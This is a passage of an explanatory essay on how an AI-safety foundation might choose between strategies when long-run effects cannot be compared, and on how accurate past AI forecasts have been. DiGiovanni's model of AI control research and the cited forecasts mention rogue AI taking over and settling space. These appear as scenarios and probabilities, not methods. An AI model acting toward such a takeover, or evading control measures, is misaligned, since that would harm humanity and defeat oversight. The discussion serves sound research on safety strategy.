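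The capacity to act later is the most flexible of these goals and fits Rumelt's advice to create options. It is also the easiest to use for another purpose, since the experts who can recognise a dangerous AI project may know how to build one. Barnett and Scher propose that governments build the ability to halt AI development. This carries the same risk, because a government could use its inspectors and legal powers against a rival's safe projects and leave its own dangerous ones alone.

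People can also keep building capacity and never use it. A foundation might train experts who train more experts, and report progress every year. To prevent this, the staff can choose at the start which decision their work should improve and who will make it. For the ministries, this could be the decision to stop a project that has failed a safety test. The exercise should then give a minister a reason to hesitate, such as a company's warning that a rival state is about to overtake it, so the staff can see whether she still orders the project to stop.

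## Suspending judgement when long-run effects cannot be compared

The foundation's staff can run an exercise to find out whether a minister would stop a dangerous AI project, but they cannot test how that decision would affect people a thousand years from now. If the distant effects are large and nobody can tell whether they are good or bad, the staff may have no justified view on whether Capacity or Research has better total consequences. Philosophers call this cluelessness. Some writers conclude that people who care equally about everyone, wherever and whenever they live, should suspend judgement about which strategy is best.

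Suspending judgement differs from thinking the strategies equally good. If Halt and Research were exactly equal, adding a tiny benefit to Research would make it the better choice. Someone who can't compare them usually still couldn't after that addition.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes simple cluelessness from complex cluelessness. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page on cluelessness illustrates the simple kind with a woman called Amy, who stops to chat with a friend in the street. The delay changes whom they meet afterwards and when, and eventually some couple conceives a different child. That child might become another Norman Borlaug, whose wheat varieties helped to prevent famines, or another Stalin. But Amy could just as easily have brought about either by walking on. She has no evidence favouring either choice, so these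 enormous possible effects cancel out in an expected value calculation.

In complex cases, people have some reasons to think one action will have better long-run effects and some reasons to think the other will, and they can't see how to weigh them. For example, faster economic growth might make people more patient and cooperative, but it might also worsen climate change, and nobody has grounds for assuming that the two effects cancel out. The overall effect of slowing AI down is unclear for the same reason.

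Greaves argues that only complex cluelessness is a serious problem. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* replies that her distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails, and that cluelessness is more troubling than she believes. The choice between AI strategies doesn't depend on this dispute, because it is a complex case on anyone's account.

Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* applies the maximality rule to complex cases. The rule permits choosing any option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every set of credences the evidence allows. When the evidence allows very different credences, many options are permitted. Mogensen finds the rule in tension with many of the priority rankings effective altruists have proposed.

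### DiGiovanni's unawareness argument

Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in a forum post also titled *Cluelessness*, defends a broader conclusion. He starts from what he calls unawareness, which means that some possible consequences of an action have never occurred to anyone, and that people describe other consequences too vaguely to value them precisely. "Misaligned AI takes over", for instance, covers an enormous variety of futures. He restated the argument in June 2026 with three premises.

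His normative premise is that a person can prefer one action to another on impartial grounds only if she expects that an idealised version of herself, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give the preferred action the higher expected value. She can form this expectation by rough, informal weighing, but it isn't enough that the action seems good by some rule of thumb.

The conceptual premise is that a person whose understanding of two actions is coarse enough has no argument for expecting the idealised value of one to be higher than, lower than or equal to the other's, so the actions are incomparable for her. DiGiovanni thinks she shouldn't give each a precise expected value, because nothing in her evidence favours one number over many others. She also shouldn't always force herself to make a best guess without numbers, since that guess could be just as arbitrary.

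The empirical premise is that people's understanding of every pair of actions is this coarse. The total consequences may depend on superintelligence and the settlement of space, which nobody has observed. People who try to improve the far future have repeatedly found considerations that turn an apparent benefit into a harm. For example, campaigning for the welfare of digital minds might prevent great cruelty, but it might also win public sympathy for AI systems that then take over. The considerations found so far may also be a biased sample, because people notice what interests them.

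DiGiovanni concludes that impartial grounds don't justify preferring any action to any other, including preferring AI safety work to doing nothing. People also have reasons that don't depend on adding up all the consequences, so he doesn't conclude that nothing matters.

He thinks people who reject the conclusion should work out which premise they reject, a choice that could greatly change how a foundation spends its money. Someone who rejects the normative premise because she thinks it reasonable to ignore effects she can't judge should arguably favour near-term causes. Someone who rejects the conceptual premise and trusts best guesses should look for the strategy that does best after counting every strange consideration she can find.

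### A model in which AI safety work may do harm

DiGiovanni illustrates the problem with a model of research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious damage even if their goals are dangerous. He supposes that the long-run future will settle into one of four states. He describes the ranges below as wild guesses.

| Long-run future | Change in its probability from control research | Value of that future |
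|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI settles space | −2 to +1 percentage points | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent people settle space | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent people settle space | Whatever makes the changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Anything else | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The total effect is the change in each future's probability multiplied by its value, added up over the four. Suppose control research works as intended and lowers the chance of the rogue AI future by 2 percentage points. The benevolent future gains 1 point, the malevolent one 0.1 and the remaining category 0.9. If the four futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0, in the order of the table, the total is

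(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 2) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058.

If the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, the total becomes −0.0122, so the research does harm even though it prevents AI takeovers. DiGiovanni allows such a low value because people might be less cooperative than AI systems, or might reflect less carefully before permanently fixing their values. With these inputs, control research does good only if the benevolent future is worth more than 1.42, about twice the value of the rogue AI future.

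The sign can also change when the values stay the same. In another pair of estimates, the research is slightly beneficial if it lowers the chance of the rogue AI future by half a percentage point, but harmful if it raises that chance by the same amount and takes more probability away from the remaining category. This might happen if AI companies that adopted control measures became complacent about alignment. DiGiovanni thinks averaging such estimates would bring back the arbitrary precision he is trying to avoid.

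The sign of the effect varies within his ranges in the model, but this doesn't show that the ranges are reasonable. Someone confident that benevolent people would make a far better future than rogue AI can dismiss the first reversal. Greaves and MacAskill, who made the positive case for AI safety work, think no reasonable set of credences is pessimistic enough to undermine that case. Complacency is harder to dismiss, because it is an ordinary way for safety work to fail and nobody has measured how often it happens.

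### Imprecise credences in the foundation's choice

The foundation's staff might think the evidence supports any credence from 20 to 40 per cent in the cooperative future, with the rest split equally between the other two futures. Their imprecise credence is then the whole range, so each strategy has a range of expected values, measured in basis points.

| Credence in future 2 | Halt | Research | Capacity |
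|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 30% | 3.9 | 3.65 | 3.55 |
| 40% | 6.2 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

Halt overtakes Capacity at a credence of about 28 per cent and Research at about 29 per cent, while Capacity overtakes Research at 33 per cent. No strategy beats another across the whole range, so under the maximality rule all three are incomparable and the foundation may fund any of them.

However, Capacity is never the best of the three in the range, because wherever it beats Research, Halt beats both. The staff would drop it if they permitted only options that are best at some credence in the range. They would keep it if the range included the more pessimistic credences of 20, 20 and 60 per cent, at which Capacity came first.

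All three strategies do better than spending nothing at every credence in the range, so the staff could suspend judgement about which grant to make without doubting that they should make one. DiGiovanni would say this result depends on treating the effects in the table as fixed and counting only the chance of avoiding catastrophe. If each entry ranged from harm to benefit, and the total also included the quality of the future, the staff might also be unable to compare the grants with spending nothing.

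### Forced choices and money pumps

The foundation can't avoid choosing what to do with its budget, since even keeping it in the bank is a choice. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that people who can't produce precise credences still have to "cash out" their uncertainty when they act. DiGiovanni replies that being forced to choose doesn't give anyone an impartial reason to prefer one option over the other. For example, a person at an unmarked fork in the road has to go left or right, but she still has no evidence about where either road leads.

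Other critics, such as Gregory Lewis, argue that people like us make better decisions when we try to maximise expected value with precise credences. DiGiovanni thinks this argument assumes what it should prove. Comparing the methods requires averaging each one's results over some set of decisions, then assuming that the present decision resembles them. That assumption is reasonable for a bank deciding on loans, but we have no results from the far future to average.

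A person with incomplete preferences may also make a series of trades that leaves her worse off. Suppose the foundation is about to fund Research and someone offers to swap the grant for Halt. The staff can't compare the two, so they may accept. They are then offered a swap from Halt to a Research grant 5 per cent smaller than the first. The smaller grant is better than Halt at a credence of 20 per cent but worse at 40 per cent, so the staff may accept again. They end up with a smaller grant than the one they gave up. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) uses money pumps of this kind to argue that rational preferences must be complete.

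DiGiovanni answers that the argument relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that what a person should choose now depends only on the options still ahead of her. Without it, staff who remember giving up the full Research grant can refuse the smaller one. DiGiovanni finds separability much less plausible than his normative premise. The reply works, but an undecided foundation then has to keep track of its past choices in a way that one with complete preferences doesn't. In any case, a money pump doesn't show whether Halt or Research has better consequences.

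### Cancelling effects, rules of thumb and intuition

MacAskill says he is happy to let unforeseeable effects cancel out. An action has a large chance of doing unexpected harm, but also of doing more good than anyone expected, so people can go back to judging it by the effects they can estimate. This reasoning works for Amy's chat in the street. DiGiovanni objects that not knowing the direction of the effects doesn't justify treating them as exactly symmetrical. When people discover a new danger in a strategy, they also learn something about the kinds of effect they had been missing.

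Robi Rahman, commenting on DiGiovanni's post, saw this as good news, because if a discovery shows which way the estimates are biased, people can correct them and act. DiGiovanni replied that discoveries point in several directions and that it is unclear what they imply overall. For instance, staff who realise that well-prepared governments might join an AI race could take this as a sign that Capacity has other hidden dangers, or decide that they have now found its main danger, and neither reading is obviously correct.

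Participants in the same debate tested the idea with an example about two piles of objects. Suppose a person has strong but conflicting evidence about which pile is heavier, and the wind then blows a little dust from one pile to the other. If her earlier evidence cancelled exactly, she should bet on the pile that gained the dust. DiGiovanni's supporters find it absurd that a little dust should settle the question when so much evidence is unresolved. But if she has to bet on one of the piles at even odds, she gives up nothing by choosing the one that gained dust, and believers in precise credences can comfortably accept that verdict.

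David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen argued in 2020 that clueless people can compare actions using simple rules of thumb instead of expected values. The foundation might follow the rule of funding whatever most reduces the danger in the next ten years. DiGiovanni asks why anyone should believe that this rule picks actions with better total consequences. Its defender has to assume that later, indirect effects are small or cancel out, and he rejects both assumptions. The same question applies to robust satisficing, since a strategy can pass in every future on the staff's list and still do badly overall. The staff could answer that they use the rule only to reduce the chance of catastrophe, but then they could no longer claim to have compared all the consequences.

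Lewis suggests a more modest defence of intuition. Forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, so their guesses about which actions help in the long run should also be better than chance. Even an intuition that is right 51 per cent of the time would give a reason to prefer one option. DiGiovanni replies that nobody has direct evidence that intuitions about total consequences are that accurate. An intuition might also reflect something else, such as which ideas are popular among the people one talks to. If the evidence is consistent with an accuracy anywhere from 45 to 55 per cent, the staff don't know whether to follow the intuition or do the opposite.

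### Ngo's objection from ordinary decisions

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, points out that people are also unaware of some possible consequences of their everyday choices and can't model those choices precisely, yet they don't conclude that they are clueless about them. DiGiovanni answers that the difference is one of degree. Two actions become incomparable when the comparison depends on arbitrary assumptions about the missing details. A person eating a sandwich understands roughly how food works and has eaten many sandwiches safely, so no sensible assumption makes the sandwich look deadly. People have neither that understanding nor that experience when they judge effects on the far future.

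A long record of safe meals is evidence about the hidden dangers of sandwiches, including dangers nobody has thought of. This holds even though, as one critic rightly objected, people can't check how much they don't know about sandwiches, because they can't examine what they haven't thought of. The comparison is less clear for decisions that are larger in scale than choosing lunch but smaller than those affecting the fate of the cosmos.

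In an exchange with DiGiovanni, Ngo argued that people could sensibly trust their survival instincts long before anyone understood evolution. Likewise, it seems reasonable to expect that following cooperative instincts, such as honesty, will help humanity avoid conflict. DiGiovanni replied that those instincts developed because they helped small groups cooperate, and that improving the far future for everyone is a very different task, in which people get no feedback on whether they are succeeding.

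Ngo then gave examples of decisions that people make only once and in unfamiliar conditions, such as whether to emigrate to America in the 1700s or genetically engineer a child. DiGiovanni wasn't sure these people had good grounds for their choices either, if they were trying to make the very long run go well.

They also disagreed about the record of the AI safety movement. Ngo thinks some of its actions have backfired and others have succeeded. He compares the movement to an adolescent gaining experience, and suggests that what it learns may matter more than its early mistakes. DiGiovanni asked why the lessons were more likely to have the larger effect than the damage already done or the next round of badly informed decisions. Ngo asked whether a theory of society and politics as good as twentieth-century economics would end the cluelessness about long-run effects. DiGiovanni said no, because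 founding a movement that improves the far future is too different from anything such a theory would cover.

He doesn't think cluelessness has to be permanent. In a July 2026 question-and-answer session on the forum, he said people are clueless mostly because they haven't yet developed the relevant theory, though he was open to the possibility that no theory could be checked or would be enough. Ben West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, starts from a similar point but is more hopeful. He treats unawareness as a limit on how much people can compute. Once they budget for that limit in their analysis, they are left with ordinary uncertainty, which he thinks precise credences naturally fit.

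Ngo's objection is most convincing for goals more immediate than the total good of the universe. A funder who wants to stop people alive today from dying in an AI catastrophe has to predict what companies and governments will do over the next decade or two. That is hard, as the foundation's table shows, but it is much closer to problems where people have some track record. DiGiovanni's argument is strongest against funders who justify their choice by its effects on trillions of future people.

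### Ruling out options without a precise credence

The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (August 2026) brought together essays answering DiGiovanni. In one of them, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, Elliott Thornley (2026) argues that even clueless people can justifiably prefer some actions to others. Suppose a person's credence in some claim could be anything from below 1 per cent to above 99 per cent. She can save 100 lives if the claim is true, save 100 lives if it is false, or save one life for certain. Neither gamble is better than saving one life for certain at every credence. But if she tossed a fair coin to choose between the gambles, she would save 50 lives in expectation whatever her credence.

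Thornley extends this to any option that is never the best at any credence. Under standard mathematical assumptions, some random mixture of the other options has a higher expected value at every credence. Capacity is such an option when the range runs from 20 to 40 per cent. The staff could roll a die and fund Halt on a six and Research otherwise. Rolling the die has an expected value of about 3.3 basis points at a credence of 20 per cent, compared with 3.2 for Capacity, and 4.1 at 40 per cent, compared with 3.9. It also has the higher expected value at every credence in between.

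The philosopher Jesse Clifton doubts that people should prefer such a lottery. Once the die has landed, the foundation has either Halt or Research, and it can't say that either is better than Capacity. The staff can avoid this problem by giving a sixth of the budget to Halt and the rest to Research. If effects are proportional to spending, the split has the same expected values as the die. The split's advantage over Capacity still depends on the range being right, because at credences of 20, 20 and 60 per cent the split is worth 2.5 basis points and Capacity 3.0.

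It is also hard to tell which real options are never best. Thornley argued that a $5 gift to a particular charity can't be the best action, since no amount of reflection would lead someone to prefer it to both giving a cent less and giving a cent more. A reader pointed out that the three gifts might be equally good, and Thornley conceded that his test didn't work. He still recommends choosing an option that is uniquely best on some reasonable set of credences. Clifton replies in Aldred's *Results* (2026), which reports on the essay competition behind the debate, that being best on one such set is very weak support for an option. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one set of credences and terrible on another on which leaving to campaign for a pause is better.

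In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Magnus Vinding (2026) objects to the maximality rule itself. If a thousand sets of credences favour one action and a single set favours the other, the rule makes the two actions incomparable, just as if the sets were evenly divided. He would let people say that one action is better to a greater or lesser degree. One of his suggestions is to compare the midpoints of the ranges of expected value. The foundation's midpoints are 3.9 for Halt, 3.65 for Research and 3.55 for Capacity, so Halt comes first by a small margin.

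In this example, though, comparing midpoints is the same as using a precise credence of 30 per cent. If the staff lowered the bottom of their range from 20 to 15 per cent, Research would move ahead of Halt. Vinding thinks this kind of gradual change is better than the maximality rule's sudden jump between a clear preference and none. Clifton and DiGiovanni worry that the ends of the range are so vague that people often couldn't say which midpoint was higher. The three judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, saw promise in the winning essays, but none of the 76 entries significantly changed their minds.

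### Bracketing

Someone who admits she is clueless about the far future might decide to ignore it. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) turns this common-sense idea into precise rules for setting aside, or "bracketing", the consequences one is clueless about and comparing actions by the rest. DiGiovanni is one of the paper's four authors, so he takes the idea seriously even though it conflicts with his normative premise.

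The paper offers two versions, which can conflict. Suppose a flood barrier would give one of two towns a benefit of 30 and the other a loss of 20, and nobody has any idea which town would gain. A third town would pay 1 towards the cost.

In bottom-up bracketing, the planner considers each town separately and sets aside those where she can't tell whether the barrier helps. That leaves only the third town, which would lose 1, so she doesn't build the barrier. In top-down bracketing, she looks for the largest group whose overall result she can judge. The three towns together gain 9 whichever way the water flows, so she builds it.

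Bottom-up bracketing appeals to people who think that reasons to help come from individuals and not from a total. But its verdict depends on what the planner counts as an individual. If she treated the first two towns as a single district, the district would gain 10 for certain and she would build the barrier. People seem a more natural unit than towns, but one of the competition's judges thought moments in a person's life were even better. Another pointed out that the verdict can depend on how one identifies the same person in two possible futures.

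Bracketing may also fail to remove the cluelessness. Donating to fight malaria seems to help some far-future people and harm others. A bottom-up planner who can judge some of those individual effects still has to weigh them against each other. One judge doubted that the best-justified versions of bracketing would guide anyone's choices.

A funder who ignores everyone born after 2100 can still have a strong reason to reduce AI risk over the next 20 years, because people alive today would be among the victims of a catastrophe. Whether bracketing favours global health or animal welfare over AI safety, as people often expect, therefore depends on how soon an AI catastrophe could happen. But bracketing the far future doesn't help the foundation choose between its three strategies. The strategies' ranges overlap because the staff can't predict whether states will cooperate, and they would need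 that prediction to compare the effects on people alive today as well.

### What can still guide a choice

A person who is clueless about total consequences can still act on reasons that don't depend on them. DiGiovanni gives honesty and compassion as examples. The foundation could refuse to fund a halt campaign that exaggerated the evidence of danger, without predicting how the exaggeration would affect the next century. Its trustees also have duties to their donors. Such reasons can rule out some ways of carrying out a strategy, but they wouldn't rule out either an honest campaign or an honest laboratory.

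Near-term benefits can help the staff choose when long-run effects cannot be compared. Experts in ministries might improve the response to cyberattacks next year, and the staff can compare that with what a laboratory or a campaign would achieve in the same period. If they choose Capacity on that basis, they should tell their donors that they chose it for its help with cyberattacks.

The foundation could also save its money until people understand more. DiGiovanni mentions this option for those who accept his first two premises but think the third does not apply to some cautious actions. He doubts that saving is an exception, because keeping resources for later also has unpredictable effects.

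Further inquiry seems the hardest option to give up. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* calls it strange that trying to become less clueless should be no better justified than doing something at random. DiGiovanni answers that learning can also lead people astray. Someone who studies which strategies are robust may talk herself into one that is worse than what she would otherwise have done. The essay accepts that this can happen but sees no reason to think it happens often enough to undermine learning in general.

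New information can also widen a range of credences, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and a person's credence in some unrelated claim ranges from 1 to 99 per cent. Someone who knows the truth about both tells her that the coin shows heads if and only if the claim is true. Her credence in heads was exactly 50 per cent, but now it also ranges from 1 to 99 per cent. Some people with imprecise credences would therefore pay to avoid free information.

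Vinding defends research and low-profile capacity building as the best-supported choices for people who are unsure about everything else. He believes unawareness counts in their favour, because much of their value lies in letting people act later on considerations nobody has thought of yet. DiGiovanni replies that the side effects of any actual programme could easily outweigh that benefit.

Some people have changed their plans because of these arguments. One reader who took up the problem in 2025 reported that they would have been significantly more likely to work on AI safety without DiGiovanni's essays. DiGiovanni allows that a person might accept the argument and keep working on AI risk because nobody has offered her a better option. He asks only that she admit this is her reason, because she will then be more willing to change course if a better option appears.

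## How much forecasts about advanced AI can tell us

The foundation's choice has depended on forecasts of whether states will cooperate, how soon dangerous systems will arrive, and how much a grant would help. People who rank strategies by expected value think such forecasts are informative enough to use, but sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor disagree. Part of this dispute is factual. Researchers have collected forecasts about AI for several years and can now compare some of them with what happened.

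How much they can learn from the comparison depends on what people were trying to estimate.

| Estimate | Example | When people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| What AI systems will be able to do within a year or two | The best score on a programming test next December | Within a year or two |
| When AI will transform the world | The year in which AI can do all of an AI company's programming | When it happens, though they can check some of the steps earlier |
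| How an action changes the chance of catastrophe | The +20 for Halt in the cooperative future | Never directly, because nobody sees the world in which the foundation chose differently |

### Predicting the next year or two

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people who predicted accurately in earlier tournaments). In late 2025 it asked how well the best AI model would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent.

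The problems on this test change over time, and GPT-5.2 was scored on the set from the third quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that models may score lower on later sets, although its question will still resolve at 33 per cent or more. One reader added that the set had only 15 problems. The four best models at the time of the survey had each solved one, for a total of three different problems between them, while GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14 per cent equals about two problems out of 15, so they were wrong by about three problems.

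In a larger exercise that covered more than test scores, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. Most worked or studied in AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table gives some of the comparisons from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
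|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Some of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. But Epoch AI calculates that even with the right figure, someone who expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion. The forecasters also gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from biological, chemical and similar weapons from "medium" to "high", and OpenAI did raise it. The foundation cares mostly about effects on the world, which the forecasters predicted less well than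 test scores, perhaps because they had better data on the scores.

The AI Futures Project made more ambitious predictions in AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates programming and then develops into superintelligence during 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by two of the scenario's writers, compares actual progress with each measurable prediction and estimates that overall progress has been about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June.

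That figure depends on the method of averaging. The graders averaged over categories because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. A simple average would give 75 per cent. In August 2026 the project graded the scenario again, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and estimated the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. But it had dropped some older predictions, including the test scores for mid-2025, so the higher figure doesn't show that AI sped up. The project also admits that some predictions were clearly wrong. China's government has not merged the country's AI projects, and public concern about AI has grown much less than predicted. Because the graders chose which predictions to count, an outsider might have given a different mark.

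Still, people can find and correct errors like these quickly. One forecaster predicted in mid-January how long the software tasks would be that AI could complete with a 50% success rate, and could see by early March that the prediction was too cautious (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

### Predicting when transformative AI will arrive

Forecasters can also use errors in their short-range forecasts to adjust the dates they predict. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. If progress continued at 75 per cent of the pace in AI 2027, this would happen in mid-2027, or in early 2028 at 60 per cent.

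Dates of this kind move a lot. The AI Futures Project's forecasts became later during 2025. In the first three months of 2026, its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but a funder who plans a five-year programme around one of these dates may have to redesign it a few months later.

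A simple model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shows why the dates are so sensitive. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up programming today, *U* the factor at which AI could replace the engineers, and *D* the time in which *u* − 1 doubles. The remaining time is

*T* = *D* × log₂[(*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI speeds up programming by a factor of 2 today, that the factor will be 20 at replacement, and that the factor minus 1 doubles every five months. Reaching 20 then takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, which gives May 2028. If today's factor is only 1.04, roughly his lower bound, the date becomes spring 2030. If it is 4, as a survey of Anthropic's staff suggested, the date becomes autumn 2027.

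Much of the disagreement about the date therefore comes from something researchers can already measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found a factor of 1.04 to 1.2 in one study. It thinks this is too low, because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part.

Errors in a long-range model can also show up years before the date it forecasts. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford the computing power that transformative AI would need, and her median estimate was 2050. A retrospective quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* finds that her forecast of company spending was close. But she assumed that algorithms would become 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the true figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, that is the difference between a 3.7-fold improvement and a 243-fold one.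 By 2022 Cotra had already moved her median to 2040.

Forecasts from different people are harder to compare because they often predict different events. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 50 per cent chance of "advanced AI" by 2060. In a later survey, superforecasters gave only a 13 per cent chance by 2070 of AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy to the same extent, and 3.75 per cent for AI that made the world economy grow by more than 15 per cent in a year. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that when analysts put the superforecasters' own estimates of costs, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model, the chance of AI causing such growth came out at about 35 per cent, about nine times their direct answer.

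Readers can also mistake what a forecast is about. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP* (2025). Panellists could all answer 23 per cent while being certain that most of the panel would not choose the rapid scenario.

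Relying on a single expert's forecast would hide much of the uncertainty. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts.

These disagreements are large enough to change the foundation's decision. Suppose the staff have a 40 per cent credence in the cooperative future, where Halt leads Capacity by 6.2 basis points to 3.9. Suppose also that the campaign needs until 2030, and achieves nothing in that future if AI has replaced programmers by then. Capacity overtakes Halt once the chance that the campaign is too late exceeds about 29 per cent. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project puts the chance that AI can replace programmers by January 2030 at 60 per cent, so the foundation should fund Capacity if it trusts him.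 The superforecasters of 2022 gave only a 1 per cent chance of AGI by 2030. AGI is a harder test than replacing programmers, but someone with their outlook would probably fund Halt.

Halstead's forecast also assumes that companies move as fast as is technically possible. If governments slow them down and the forecast date passes, nobody will be able to tell whether he was wrong.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

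The 2022 tournament was meant to test whether experts and skilled generalists could resolve their disagreements about risks to humanity. Between June and October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and related subjects made forecasts and argued about them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round.

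The tournament's organisers could not reward forecasters in 2100 for being right about extinction, so they paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted what others would forecast. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
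| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |

The two groups differed most about AI, with the experts' probability of extinction from AI about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. The researchers suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because no result would embarrass them soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

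The format may also be to blame. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* complained that they had to argue through written comments with mostly anonymous teammates, and one said they had waited more than a week for replies. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The participants were also an unusual sample, since 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

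The wording of a question can also greatly affect people's estimates. In a related survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages. A member of the institute's staff thought the wording had less influence on the tournament's participants because they had more practice with probabilities or firmer views. That seems likely, but an effect a hundred thousand times smaller would still change an estimate about tenfold, slightly more than the eightfold gap between the two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI.

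Not all skilled forecasters share the superforecasters' low estimates. Samotsvety, a group of 13 forecasters, put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent, assuming no earlier catastrophe. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 2.13 per cent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a takeover need not kill anyone, but the difference in definitions probably can't explain the whole gap.

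### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, researchers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of these were about AI tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
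| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, where the experts were less accurate. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individually, neither the experts nor the superforecasters were more accurate than a simple rule that extends the current trend.

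The participants' median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, which partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt about averages. But the median didn't beat the trend rule, and combining forecasts can't remove an error that most forecasters share, as they did about AI.

Someone might conclude that the experts also deserve more trust about extinction. Suppose she starts by trusting both groups equally and treats the four AI results as one piece of evidence, because they all reflect the same rapid progress. The experts gave these results about 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so she should now give the experts about 72 per cent of her trust. Her blended estimate of extinction from AI then rises from 1.7 to 2.3 per cent.

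Even this step assumes that people who predict test scores well also judge extinction risk well. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk. Similarly, in Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 predicted what would happen in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree about next year's models and still disagree about whether a much more capable system would turn against people, and they will learn little about that from next year's scores.

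### Why there is no record for the effects of actions

If the chance of avoiding catastrophe starts at 80 per cent, Research would raise it by 0.036 percentage points at the staff's starting credences. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference directly, at the usual standard of statistical significance, someone would have to compare about 19 million worlds with the grant to 19 million without it.

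Conditional forecasts come a little closer to what the foundation needs. The superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. Organisers could likewise ask forecasters for the risk with a treaty and without one. But only one of these cases will occur. States that sign a treaty also probably trust each other more than states that refuse, so a lower forecast with a treaty might reflect that trust rather than the treaty's effect.

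One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that people can grade a model's programming but have no comparable measure of whether it is aligned. So forecasters lack good feedback on one of the main things alignment research is supposed to change.

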